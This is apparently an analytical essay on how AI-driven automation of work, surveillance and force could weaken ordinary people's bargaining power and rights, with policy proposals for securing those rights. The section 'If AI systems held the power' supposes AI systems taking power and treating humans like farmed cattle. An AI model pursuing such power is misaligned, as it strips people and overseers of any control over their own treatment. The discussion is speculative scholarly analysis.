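Partial automation could even increase some workers' leverage. AI companies need electricians and builders for their data centres, and OpenAI has formed a partnership with North American building unions to find more of them. Their position is a little like that of Iran's oil workers in 1978, since a small number of them could stop something very valuable. But they would be bargaining for themselves, and might not use their leverage to help people who had lost their jobs.

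Rich countries get roughly half of their tax revenue from income taxes and social security contributions, most of which comes from people's work. If that work disappeared, governments could tax AI companies, but the companies would then have the leverage that comes from funding the government. A government that depended on three or four companies for its revenue would have to listen to them, much as Kuwait's rulers once had to listen to merchants.

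### What had happened to jobs by late 2026

So far AI has not removed workers' leverage across any whole economy. The clearest effect is on young workers. Using American employment records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025) that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to other workers. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, put employment among these young workers 19 percent below that of their peers, but did not find widespread displacement. This matches the first stage of what Drago and Laine expect, in which companies stop hiring juniors before they dismiss anyone, but employers also cut junior hiring for reasons unrelated to AI.

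In June, Semafor's *Anthropic’s Amodei calls for workers’ rights over AI* called AI's effect on jobs ambiguous, citing reports of small, quiet layoffs in China and a rise in American job openings. Company announcements are a poor guide, since Altman says that almost every company making layoffs blames AI "whether or not it really is about AI". The Post Millennial's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that useless people could be pacified* quotes Altman saying in May that he had expected a larger effect on entry-level office jobs and was "delighted to be wrong".

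Forecasts predict more harm to workers than the data show. Open Magazine's *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns* describes three scenarios Anthropic published for the American economy up to 2030. Output rises in all of them, but with faster automation, office workers face flat wages or unemployment, and more of the gains go to capital. Amodei thinks there is a "decent possibility" of significant and lasting job losses despite efforts to prevent them.

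Workers have also shown that they can still bargain over AI itself. Ramamurti, in *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI*, points to American screenwriters, who struck in 2023 and won a ban on studios using AI to generate original material in place of human writers. The strike worked because the studios could not yet replace the writers.

### Why soldiers matter more than jobs

On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against East Germany's Communist government. Thousands of armed police, soldiers and militiamen were waiting for them, but the local commanders let the march pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. The government had monitored its opponents with one of the most thorough surveillance systems in history, but it fell partly because its forces did not shoot them.

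Every ruler so far has needed people to carry out orders, even rulers who relied on oil revenue and hardly needed their subjects' work. Kulveit and colleagues think this restrains governments in two ways. A government that badly mistreats the families and neighbours of its soldiers may find that the army overthrows it, or stands aside while others do. Individual soldiers and officials can also refuse particular orders.

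If an order to fire on a crowd has to pass through five commanders, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of passing it on, the order gets through only about a third of the time. A ruler who could send it directly to machines would have it carried out almost every time. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* raises the same worry about an automated drone army, which would obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to object to.

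Automated force would weaken people whether or not AI had taken their jobs. If most people lost their work but soldiers were still human, the soldiers would have jobless parents and friends, and a government could not be sure whose side they would take. If people kept their jobs but machines did the policing, a government or employer could use the machines to make people work on worse terms. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model suggests that the temptation to do this is strongest when labour is valuable, so being needed would not protect these workers.

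Armies are still far from this. Drones cause a large share of the casualties in Ukraine, but people build them, launch them and mostly steer them. A more automated army would still need engineers, chip suppliers and people who control access to its systems, and a ruler might come to fear them as earlier rulers feared their generals. Drago and Laine are unsure whether AI would make coups easier, because fewer people would have to agree to one, but the existing government could also control its forces more tightly.

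### Surveillance and unrest in China

Surveillance used to take many people. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, notes that the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had around 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants near its end, or about one for every 60 inhabitants. With AI, a state could watch everyone using a small fraction as many people.

The best evidence that AI already helps governments limit protest comes from China. In a 2023 study, the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared local purchases of facial recognition systems with local unrest. Officials bought more of the technology after unrest increased. Weather that usually brings protesters out was then followed by less unrest in places that had bought more. Using the weather helps separate the technology's effect from that of local grievances, though places that buy cameras may also tighten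 control in other ways.

Surveillance has made protest in China riskier for each person, but not impossible. In November 2022 large numbers of people in many cities demonstrated against Covid restrictions, and the government gave way, dropping most of the restrictions within weeks. The police used phone data and cameras to trace some of the protesters.

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) describes a trade-off that better cameras do not remove. A system that predicts trouble needs a threshold for raising the alarm, and that threshold determines how many organisers it misses and how many innocent people it accuses. Suppose a country has ten million adults, of whom 1,000 are organising protests. A sensitive system might find 900 of them but wrongly flag 1 percent of everyone else, which is about 100,000 innocent people. A stricter system that flags only one innocent person in 10,000 will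 accuse about 1,000, but might miss 600 organisers. China has swung between tightening and loosening. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* similarly concludes that autocracies are not simply gaining from AI.

However, the limit that false alarms place on a ruler depends partly on his subjects' leverage. Accusing 100,000 innocent people hurts him if they are workers, taxpayers or relatives of soldiers. If he needed none of them, he could tolerate many more false alarms.

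### Where the comparison with oil holds

Oil income seems able to weaken political rights, at least where the government itself collects the money. Drago and Laine think income from AI could do more harm, for two reasons. Oil states still need people to run their armies and offices, and they have a reason to educate their citizens because the oil may run out. A government with enough AI might not need people for that work or have a reason to educate them.

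The comparison is also weaker because the countries leading in AI include long-established democracies, which few oil states were. Drago and Laine cite research by the economists Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not.

Oil also produces large profits because only a few places have it. If many companies sold similar AI, competition might push down prices and leave much of the benefit with customers. The profits would then go to the owners of whatever remained scarce, such as chips, land or electricity. A government might find it harder to fund itself from these profits than from a single state oil company, although a company or country with a long lead in AI would be closer to Saudi Arabia's position.

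Oil states also vary widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. From 1995 to 2014, both countries had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person, and each had kept the same autocrat in power since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

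Rulers who do not need their people's taxes may still look after them. Eibl and Hertog argue that whether they do depends on how they judge threats to their survival. Oman's sultan came to power during an armed rebellion in the south, which gave him a reason to win people over. If Eibl and Hertog are right, Oman is less reassuring than it looks, because AI that could reliably suppress rebellion would remove that reason.

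### What might take the place of leverage

AI may also give ordinary people new ways to put pressure on the powerful. Page describes an experiment with about 3,000 people in which those who used AI to look into political questions got better at telling true claims from false ones, by about as much as those who used ordinary internet searches. In Brazil, activists launched a project in 2016 whose software, Rosie, searches politicians' expenses for suspicious claims and publishes what it finds, work that used to take more time than most citizens could spare.

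Better information can make existing leverage more effective, but it does not replace it. A voter who learns that her MP has been fiddling his expenses can vote against him, but the knowledge would do little if he no longer needed her vote. AI might also help people coordinate resistance, but only resistance that could harm the ruler's interests would matter. Page adds that the AI would have to serve its user. An assistant that slanted its answers towards its maker's interests, or reported its users to the police, would work against them.

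Governments and wealthy groups can use the same tools. The Digitalist Papers' *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem* (2026) argues that AI helps everyone pursue the goals they already had. A challenger with little money can produce campaign material cheaply, and so can a foreign intelligence service. *Is AI Good for Democracy?* reports that Brazil's courts began using AI to sort their cases and then received more cases filed with its help. Whether citizens gain overall probably depends on who can afford the better systems and on whether information or force decides a contest.

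The right to vote raises a more serious objection to the fourth premise. The law in modern democracies does not make voting conditional on having a job. If AI displaced most workers, they would be a majority of the electorate, with an unusually strong shared interest in taxing the companies that had replaced them. Politicians would have to offer them something to win elections.

However, states have taken the vote from people who depend on them before. Britain, for example, barred most men who received poor relief from voting until 1918. Drago and Laine doubt that voters would achieve much redistribution. They cite the historian Walter Scheidel, who found that large falls in inequality have come from total war, revolution, the collapse of states or plague, and almost never from peaceful politics. They expect countries to compete for AI companies instead of taxing them heavily. Boix (2021),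 in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, is more hopeful, because growth may offset some of the harm and democratic governments can respond to it.

Kulveit and colleagues think elections could survive but matter less. Politicians might rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them, until neither they nor the voters understood the laws well enough to change them. This is harder to resist than a cancelled election because there would be no single day when people could see that they had lost something. But it is also more speculative, and a government elected to tax AI companies would not need to understand every law to do so.

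### Partial and complete loss

Much of the disagreement comes from treating a partial loss of leverage as a complete one. The claims in this debate depend on quite different things happening.

| Claim | What it requires | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Some workers lose bargaining power | AI does their particular jobs cheaply | Early signs among young workers |
| Governments have less reason to invest in people | Most revenue no longer depends on people's work | Not true of any large economy |
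| A general strike cannot force a government to give way | Machines run power, food and transport without people | Not close |
| Rulers can suppress a revolt without loyal soldiers | Automated surveillance and weapons, whatever happens to jobs | Surveillance is advancing, while armies still depend on people |
| Most people's rights depend on the goodwill of the powerful | All of the above, and elections that no longer bind the government | Not close |

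The first claim requires only modest progress in AI, while the last requires nearly everything to go wrong at once. If most people lost only their leverage as workers, they would be like pensioners, who are no longer needed at work but can still vote governments out. It would be much more dangerous if governments also no longer needed human soldiers, because a government that lost an election could then refuse to leave.

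Even so, a partial loss of leverage may matter before anyone notices its effects. Suppose ending democracy would save an elite 20 percent of its income in taxes but cost it 50 percent through strikes and resistance. If automation cut that cost to 25 percent, the elite would still have no reason to act, and people would keep all their rights despite losing half their leverage. But a much smaller further drop, to 15 percent, would make ending democracy profitable and put those rights at risk.

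## Whether the powerful would honour the rights of people they do not need

Suppose machines did nearly all the work and enforced the government's orders, and taxes on the machines' owners funded the government. Most people could then neither harm the elite nor withhold anything it needed, so their rights would last only if the elite wanted to honour them or benefited from doing so.

### Creatures too weak to resist

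In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the philosopher David Hume imagined a similar case, in which rational creatures lived among us but were so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us, or make us suffer for provoking them. He thought humanity would require us to treat them gently, but justice would place no limit on us, and they could have no rights or property. He wrote that "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions," and that they would have to hand over whatever we wanted.

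This follows from Hume's view that rules of justice exist because they are useful. A farmer who leaves his neighbour's sheep alone gains if the neighbour leaves his alone too, but he gains nothing by sparing someone who could never take a sheep from him. Annette Baier points out in *Hume on Resentment* that the creatures Hume imagines are rational, so they can obey orders and resent their position. They could also follow the rules of justice, but they lose the protection of those rules because their resentment has no effect on anyone stronger.

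Hume also thought that justice would lapse amid extreme abundance, when nobody needs property. AI might create great wealth without ending the need for property, since a few people could own most of that wealth. Hume believed that a being who could supply all its own needs would have no reason for "mutual regards and forbearance". Someone whose machines provided everything would be in nearly that position.

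Hume's real examples cast doubt on whether the powerful would treat the weak gently. He wrote that Europeans' great superiority over the "Indians" tempted them to imagine that these people were too weak to be owed justice, and that the Europeans then threw off the restraints of humanity as well as those of justice. They had also exaggerated their own superiority. In many countries, he wrote, men reduced women to something like slavery and were strong enough when united to keep them there. But he thought women could usually break up the men's alliance through charm and persuasion. Unlike most colonised people, women lived with those who had power over them.

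### Whether we owe justice to people who cannot contribute

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive morality from rational self-interest in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Suppose two shopkeepers agree to mind each other's shops during their holidays. Once the first is back from his holiday, he could save a week's work by breaking his word. Gauthier argues that he should keep it, even if he is selfish, because people who can tell he is a cheat will not make such agreements with him. He does best by becoming someone who keeps fair agreements with others who do the same.

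Gauthier's argument gives a self-interested person no reason to be fair to anyone whose help he will never want. Gauthier accepted that a morality of this kind leaves out animals and people born with severe disabilities. An elite that had become trustworthy while it still needed people might keep its old agreements with them, but it would have no selfish reason to make new ones.

*Justice and Reciprocity* (Lister 2010) describes the main objections to basing justice on mutual benefit. Brian Barry argued that when one side is much stronger, it can dominate the other instead of cooperating, so a theory of this kind permits rules that most of us find deeply unjust. Allen Buchanan objected that such theories offer severely disabled people charity rather than justice. He thought people have basic rights because of what they are like, whether or not they are useful to others.

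Buchanan also argued that whether someone can contribute depends partly on how a society organises its work. A man who cannot read may be a valuable worker in a farming village but have nothing to offer an insurance office. If AI left most people unable to contribute, the owners of the machines would have helped to choose the economy that made them so. The owners could hardly treat that inability as a natural fact that settles what they owe those people.

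Allan Gibbard proposed a middle position, in which we treat people well on principle if they treat us well, without calculating the benefit. Barry replied that this still excludes anyone with nothing to give. Lister answers that someone who could do his share but refuses fails to respect others as equals, while a severely disabled person who cannot contribute shows nobody any disrespect. By this reasoning, people replaced by machines would keep their claim to a fair share if they were willing to do their part.

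These arguments concern what the powerful ought to do, and they would protect people only if the powerful accepted them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* (2013) reports a less demanding argument by Lawrence Becker, that even selfish, hard-bargaining people would agree to provide for the disabled because they and those they love are likely to need such care themselves. This is a good reason to fund hospitals, since money cannot prevent illness or old age, but a weaker reason to support the poor. A billionaire with investments all over the world has little reason to expect ever to live on a public allowance, though he might worry that his great-grandchildren will.

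### What support would cost

The best practical reason for optimism is that supporting people might be very cheap. In the earlier example, rich people are 20 percent of the population, the average income is 3, and under democracy a poor person has 1.8. Suppose that machines have taken over the work and the poor earn nothing. If output stayed the same, giving each of them 1.8 would take 48 percent of it. But if output grew a hundredfold, the average income would be 300 and the same support would take about 0.5 percent of output. Each rich person would have an income of 1,500 and pay about 7 of it.

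The economy would take about 156 years to grow a hundredfold at 3 percent a year, or 48 years at 10 percent. After tenfold growth, the support would still cost nearly 5 percent of output, so the argument is weakest in the early years, when people have just lost their jobs.

An elite that could afford to support everyone might still choose not to. In 2024 the main donor countries gave 0.33 percent of their national income in official aid, less than half the 0.7 percent target that the United Nations adopted in 1970. Some of that money buys influence, but the figure is a rough guide to how much rich people give to strangers who have little power over them, and it looks stingy. However, the same share of the hundredfold economy would give each poor person about 1.2, more than the income of 1 they had under elite rule before the economy grew. Even a stingy elite might therefore keep everyone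 fed and housed, as long as the prices of food and housing did not rise much.

Those prices might rise a great deal. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and that markets might stop supplying some things people need because selling to AI systems would be more profitable. Some people might be unable to afford a home even if entertainment were almost free.

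Suppose half of the 1.8 goes on food, housing and heating. If these became ten times as expensive, support would take 2.6 percent of output. If their price rose a hundredfold, in line with the economy, it would take 24 percent. Past growth did not raise food prices this way, because farms became much more productive. But the supply of land near cities and power stations is harder to increase, and nobody has yet had to compete for it with a buyer that could use nearly all of it.

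### Law and rivalry among the powerful

Members of the elite would still need courts to enforce their contracts with one another, and weaker people have sometimes benefited from sharing the same courts, but the elite does not have to share them. In 1913 South Africa's parliament barred black people, who were about two-thirds of the population, from buying land outside reserves covering about 7 percent of the country. The courts went on enforcing contracts between white farmers, banks and mining companies. This fits Hume's view that rules of justice extend as far as people find them useful and "lose their force when carried one step farther".

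A general law of property might protect some people, because the owner of a data centre may worry that a government able to seize a cottage could seize his buildings next. British MPs had a similar fear in 1833, when they compensated slave owners to avoid setting a precedent for taking property. But this fear helps only people who own something, because cutting the allowance of a person with no property would set no precedent that alarmed the rich.

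Rivals within the elite might also compete for the public's support, as Louis-Napoléon did when he gave French workers back the vote because he wanted millions of votes to strengthen his claim to rule. If elections still decided who governed, people would have some leverage, so this reason partly assumes that they have not lost it all. If elections decided nothing, extra machines would usually help a contender more than popular support would. Popular support might still tip the balance between two almost equally strong contenders, or matter to a ruler who wanted people to think he deserved his position.

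Governments and employers generally compete for people who are useful to them. After the Black Death, landowners tried to attract one another's peasants because they were short of workers. Countries now offer special visas to engineers and doctors, but they rarely compete to take in refugees.

Rivalry between countries could also give governments a reason to spend less on people and more on growth or defence. Suppose two countries start equal, and each unit of output they invest permanently raises annual output by 0.2 units. If one spends 0.5 percent of its output supporting its people and the other invests that money instead, the second will be about 5 percent richer after fifty years. Few governments would abandon their citizens for that. But if support costs 24 percent of output, the second country will be roughly ten times as rich, and could probably defeat the first. Expensive land and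 energy would therefore make it dangerous for a government to keep supporting its people, because they would raise the cost of support.

### Beliefs and successors

Many powerful people believe that others have rights whether or not they are useful. Such beliefs have protected people with almost no leverage, such as convicted murderers and disabled children, at least where protecting them took little sacrifice. An elite that no longer feared anyone might find it easier to be humane, if Buchanan and Powell are right that people widen their moral concern when they feel safe.

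But every later generation of the elite would have to feel the same way. If each new ruler had a 90 percent chance of honouring other people's rights, the chance of ten in a row doing so would be about 35 percent. A kind ruler could restore some of what a cruel predecessor had taken away, but not if the predecessor had let people starve or ensured that only someone like him could follow.

Later generations of the rich would also grow up in different conditions. Today's rich went to school in countries where their parents needed employees and politicians needed votes, and most have worked with people poorer than themselves. Their great-grandchildren might know hardly anyone outside their own class. Hume's remark about Europeans suggests that having great power can change what people believe about those who lack it.

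### Which rights would be likeliest to last

Material support, civil liberty and political power would cost the elite very different amounts. The table uses the example in which each rich person has an income of 1,500 and the poor earn nothing.

| What the poor keep | Cost to each rich person | Share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Support of 1.8 each | 7 | 0.5 percent |
| The same support, with food, housing and heating a hundred times dearer | 364 | 24 percent |
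| The vote, which they use to set the highest workable tax (40 percent) | 480 | 32 percent |

The vote is by far the most expensive right at ordinary prices, because a poor majority could use it to claim a large part of what the machines produced, giving each poor person 120 instead of 1.8. Real electorates seldom tax the rich as heavily as they could, so the table probably overstates the danger to the elite. But even a 5 percent tax would cost a rich person 60, about eight times as much as basic support. An elite with nothing to fear could save most of that money by ending meaningful elections and paying everyone a small allowance, which is roughly the arrangement in some Gulf states.

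The elite would lose almost nothing by allowing many civil liberties. It would gain little from stopping people worshipping, marrying or travelling as they pleased. It would have no reason to censor harmless people either, but it might not be sure who was harmless, and could ban meetings and watch private conversations as a precaution. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the state would lose less by rolling back civil liberties once it no longer depended on people. They also argue that if people lived on payments from the state, the state would gain economic leverage over them. For example, it could stop paying anyone who protested.

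Property is an exception, because people who want the land someone lives on must go without it to respect that person's right to keep their home. The Native nations of the Great Lakes lost most of their land to settlers who had little use for the people living on it.

Food, shelter and private freedoms are therefore more likely to survive than free political speech, and the vote is the least likely to survive in any form that matters. But what survived might no longer be a right. A person has a legal right to support if she can go to court and make the government pay. An allowance that continues only because the elite is kind is what Hume called "gentle usage", even if it is generous and reliable.

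### One ruler, many rivals or a broad class of owners

The outlook also depends on how many people hold power. A single ruler without rivals would face no competitive pressure to spend less on people, and basic support would cost him next to nothing. But everyone's safety would depend on his character and then on his successor's, because no court could overrule a ruler whose machines enforced every judgment. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had long-ruling autocrats and similar resource income, but young children were many times more likely to die in Equatorial Guinea.

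With many rich rivals, support becomes easier to secure, because only some of them have to be generous. Owners of 1 percent of output could pay for the basic support of the whole population by giving up about half their income. Safety becomes harder to secure, because everyone with enough force has to leave people alone. If twenty owners each had an army of machines and an independent 95 percent chance of leaving ordinary people in peace, the chance that all twenty would do so is about 36 percent. The others could stop an offender, and would have good reason to if he attacked one of them, but they might be less willing to risk a war for people who could do nothing for them in return.

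A broad class of owners offers more protection than a narrow one, partly through families. Suppose one person in five is an owner and everyone has ten close relatives. If ownership were spread at random, about 89 percent of people would have at least one owner among their relatives. If only one person in 10,000 were an owner, about 0.1 percent would. Wealth runs in families, so the first figure is too high, but the difference between the two cases would still be large. A broad class of owners would also have to settle disputes among themselves under general laws, because there would be too many of them to make private arrangements.

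Broad classes have oppressed others, though. White voters in Mississippi were numerous, and Kuwait's citizens far outnumber its ruling family, but neither group extended its political rights to the black southerners or migrant workers living beside it. In both places, few families moved between the stronger and weaker groups, and almost nobody in the stronger group expected ever to be in the weaker one.

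### If AI systems held the power

If AI systems held the power themselves, today's elite would be as weak as everyone else, and some of the reasons for respecting people's rights would disappear. AI systems would have no human relatives and no reason to fear becoming poor humans themselves. A human elite also needs clean air, a tolerable climate and farmland. It cannot easily keep all of these to itself, so poorer people get some of the benefit, as they did from the sewers of Victorian London. AI systems would need electricity and cooling, and might have no use for the rest. Supporting everyone might still cost only 0.5 percent of output, but the systems running the economy would gain nothing from the conditions that keep people alive.

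Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, give a reason for AI systems to respect law. They propose the "Algorithmic Corporation", a company that humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and lose its assets if it broke the law. They expect that many such companies would gain from trading with one another, and so would have reason to act together against any AI system that threatened the legal order. This would give the companies a reason to protect their trading partners, but most people would have nothing to trade. The proposal would protect people better if they owned shares in the companies.

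Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that AI-run companies would come to control much of the economy. They reply that governments could tax the companies and share the proceeds, and that such taxes might discourage work less than taxes on people do, since AI systems may not value leisure. People could also vote to keep AI out of critical sectors, or to let only companies with good records grow large. These measures are sensible while elections still bind whoever runs the economy, but they would be of little use once AI systems could ignore election results.

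After that, people's treatment would depend almost entirely on the systems' goals. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in such an economy to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. In one respect AI rule might be safer than human rule, because developers can copy an AI system with its goals intact, whereas human rulers die and their heirs may think differently. A system that cared about people's rights might honour them for centuries, but one that did not care could last just as long.

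## Ways to secure rights before the leverage goes

Suppose 1,000 dockers work at a port that will run without them in three years, and a strike today would cost the port £70 million. They could demand an extra £10,000 a year each. The port would probably pay until the machines arrived and then stop, so each docker would get £30,000. Or they could demand shares in the port that pay each of them £3,000 a year. If they still hold the shares after 20 years, each will have received £60,000. Either demand would cost the port less than the strike, but once the machines arrive, the port will have no reason to agree to either.

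A group whose leverage is about to fall faces the commitment problem from the weaker side, so it should seek arrangements that are hard to reverse, even if they bring in less money at first. The dockers gain from choosing the shares only if they keep them for more than ten years, so protection against the port cancelling the shares matters more than the size of the dividend. A large lump sum would also work if they could invest it safely. But the port may not have the money yet, and savings cannot buy everything a group may want, such as a say in government.

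The port's interest is to delay. If it can keep the talks going for three years, it need not concede anything.

Uncertainty about who will win gives both sides a reason to settle early. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which the United States and China each have an even chance of using AI to dominate the other. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser one. If each country values every tenfold increase equally, the gamble is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would much prefer a guaranteed 5,000. Once one country is clearly ahead, it has little to gain from sharing. An investor and an accountant who don't know whose income AI will destroy could gain from a similar deal, although courts might not enforce a contract over income that doesn't exist yet.

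Some trade unionists think workers should bargain now. Labor Notes' *Labor’s Answer to A.I.?* calls for shorter working weeks now, while AI has displaced few workers and their leverage "remains intact". The TUC's *Workers actually have significant leverage on AI right now* makes a similar claim about Britain. Employment figures support the unions so far, though unions have an interest in their members believing this. But a writer in The New Republic argues that displaced office workers will be too scattered to make demands together. Office workers may also lose their leverage first. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) notes that a shortage of robots could temporarily favour manual workers.

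Anthropic's policy framework, as The Decoder describes it, would introduce investment accounts for newborns when unemployment is around 5 percent, but would hold off on basic income and AI wealth funds until unemployment passes historic highs. If rights have to be secured before people lose their bargaining power, that is late for a wealth fund, though mass unemployment would also create many angry voters.

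The main proposals would rely on different things to keep them in place.

| Proposal | What would keep it in place | Who would have to agree | Easiest way to undo it | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public fund or personal shares | Beneficiaries who vote, and owners' shared interest in property law | Legislatures, and judges if companies sue | Cut the dividend or sell the shares | Alaska, Norway |
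| Tax on AI use | The government's need for revenue from many people | Each country's legislature | An ordinary budget, or foreign pressure | Value-added tax, digital services taxes |
| Constitutional guarantee | A clear rule that shows people when to resist | Usually a large majority | Reinterpret or ignore it | Germany's constitution |
| Limits on automated force | Clear rules, and the government's continued need for human police and soldiers | Legislatures, and in practice the government they bind | Emergency exceptions | The Posse Comitatus Act |
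| AI that refuses unlawful orders | The system's training, and whoever controls it | Developers and the governments that buy from them | Retrain or replace the system | Soldiers' duty to refuse criminal orders |

### Owning a share of the machines

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank proposals by how much control they give people over the machines that produce the income. A basic income gives people cash but no control beyond their vote. A public wealth fund makes the state a shareholder, so the state can influence a company and collect dividends even if the company moves abroad. Personal shares let people do this themselves, without relying on the state.

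Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a public fund on 18 June 2026. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the largest AI companies would pay a one-time tax of 50 percent of their stock. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's voting shares to block harmful decisions. A 5 percent annual dividend would pay everyone in America just over $1,000. President Trump has shown interest in a similar idea, but Semafor's *Debatable* reports plenty of scepticism in Congress.

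OpenAI has also proposed a public wealth fund, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. In July 2026, dpa-AFX, citing the Financial Times, reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Proposes 5% Equity Stake* that Altman had suggested giving a US fund 5 percent of the company. If every company in Sanders's estimate gave 5 percent instead of 50, the dividend would be about $100 a person. A writer in The Fulcrum objects that Altman's plan would also end after ten years. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies want insurance against regulation and their own struggle to make a profit. If so, they are offering a small concession to avoid a larger one, much as Earl Grey did in 1830.

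In Alaska, the principal of a public fund has proved harder to cut than the dividend it pays. The state has put oil revenue into its Permanent Fund since 1976 and paid residents a dividend since 1982. Its constitution protects the principal but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor halved the dividend with a veto, and the state's supreme court upheld his power to do so the next year. Legislators have also cut the dividend while leaving the fund intact, although every resident stood to lose. The dividend for 2026 is $1,200, down from more than $3,200 in 2022. The fund holds $91 billion and now helps to pay for the state budget, according to *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026).

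Other public funds have changed even faster. When the United States set up Social Security in the 1930s, politicians of both parties worried that the government would invest the program's large reserves in private business. Congress restricted the reserves to government bonds, and within four years it had largely abandoned the plan to build up the reserves, according to the Hoover Institution. The American Action Forum similarly argues that government directors under Sanders's bill would discourage new products.

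A public fund could also make the government less dependent on its people. A state that owned half of the AI industry could fund itself from dividends, as Kuwait's rulers do from oil. The fund would protect people only if the money went to them directly or they could still vote the government out. Norway spends its fund's returns on public services, and its voters choose the government that spends them.

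Personal shares avoid this problem, but people can sell them. In 1992 Russia gave almost every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold theirs cheaply or put them into investment funds that collapsed, and a small group ended up owning the most valuable firms. Trammell and Ho note that governments could restrict sales.

Shareholders also depend on courts to enforce their rights. If a company stopped paying, a shareholder would need a judge to rule against it and officials to collect the money. Someone who controlled automated police could ignore the ruling, so ownership cannot protect people who have lost every other kind of leverage.

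Of all these proposals, giving people control over computing power comes closest to creating new withdrawal leverage, like that of a strike. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that states could give each citizen a key to a portion of computing power, which only that citizen could switch on or lease out. Trammell and Ho consider going further, with "kill switches" that let owners shut down or even destroy their machines. They admit that this might sound cartoonish and that, done badly, it would carry immense risks. Any such scheme would also have to cover new computers as they are added. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* cites an estimate that the computing power used for the most advanced AI doubles every six months. At that rate, keys to 20 percent of today's computing power would control only 5 percent of the total a year later.

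### Taxing AI use

A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of one, that a language model reads or writes. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a tax on tokens at the point of sale. At a rate of 10 percent, Argentina would collect $10 when a user there bought $100 worth, wherever the seller kept its computers. Businesses that used AI to make something else would not pay.

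Companies could under-report their tokens, so Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud providers check the reported counts against their own records. If that failed, the company would pay a standard rate for its type of model, an idea they take from Norway's oil taxes. As a last resort, auditors would look inside the model. Irwin and colleagues admit that the first two methods are unsolved problems, and that a company running a free model on its own computers could escape the checks.

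One proposal is for governments to pass a tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens, but to start collecting it only once AI profits are very large, to avoid discouraging innovation. Such a tax would raise no money for years, so it would have no beneficiaries to defend it, and it would take effect when AI companies could best afford to lobby for repeal. Similarly, Britain's earnings-related pension was easy to cut in 1986 because few people had yet received much from it.

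The tax would keep a government dependent on its people only while they had money that did not come from the state. If a woman lived on a state allowance of £10,000 and spent £2,000 of it on AI, a 10 percent tax would collect £200 of the government's own money. Irwin and colleagues limit their proposal to the period when people are still the main consumers.

Foreign pressure could also end the tax. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large digital companies, most of them American. In response, Canada dropped the tax the day before the first payments were due. Irwin and colleagues think that a group of countries as large as the European Union could better resist such pressure.

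### Writing rights into constitutions

A constitution could guarantee everyone a vote and an income whether or not they work. Germany's 1949 constitution goes further than most by forbidding any amendment that would abolish democracy or the principle of human dignity. Such a rule can help people coordinate against an attempt to break it, since the attempt is easy to see. However, the Fifteenth Amendment did little for black southerners during the decades when it went largely unenforced.

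Entrenchment can also protect injustice. The American constitution barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and barred amendments to that clause until then. Planters had secured an arrangement that was hard to reverse, which is the strategy the timing argument supports, and enslaved people suffered as a result. People are also more likely to make mistakes when they are guessing about a new technology. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* therefore suggests limiting how much of their future resources people can commit, and letting them void deals that were clearly misconceived when they were made.

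An expiry date, another safeguard that Forethought mentions, would defeat the purpose here, because people who had lost their leverage by then could not get the guarantee renewed on the same terms. It would be better to let the people who hold a right decide whether to give it up. The American constitution does this for states, which cannot lose their equal vote in the Senate without their own consent.

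### Limits on automated police and armies

All these protections would be weaker if a government could enforce its will without human soldiers. Amodei proposes banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, including by the police. He suggests that judges or a legal panel could hold an "off switch" for the autonomous weapons that armies use abroad. He would also stop American agencies from buying people's data in bulk to analyse it, and would give anyone facing government action access to AI as capable as the government's.

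Since February 2025 the European Union has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searching for a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. The law does not cover armies or national security, so a government determined to keep power might well claim a military or security purpose to get around the ban.

The American precedent is the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, which limits when the government can use the army to enforce the law. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the Trump administration had broken it by using troops in Los Angeles, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold. Limits on force can also hurt people with little power. Southern Democrats wanted the act because federal troops had been protecting black voters.

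### Machines that refuse

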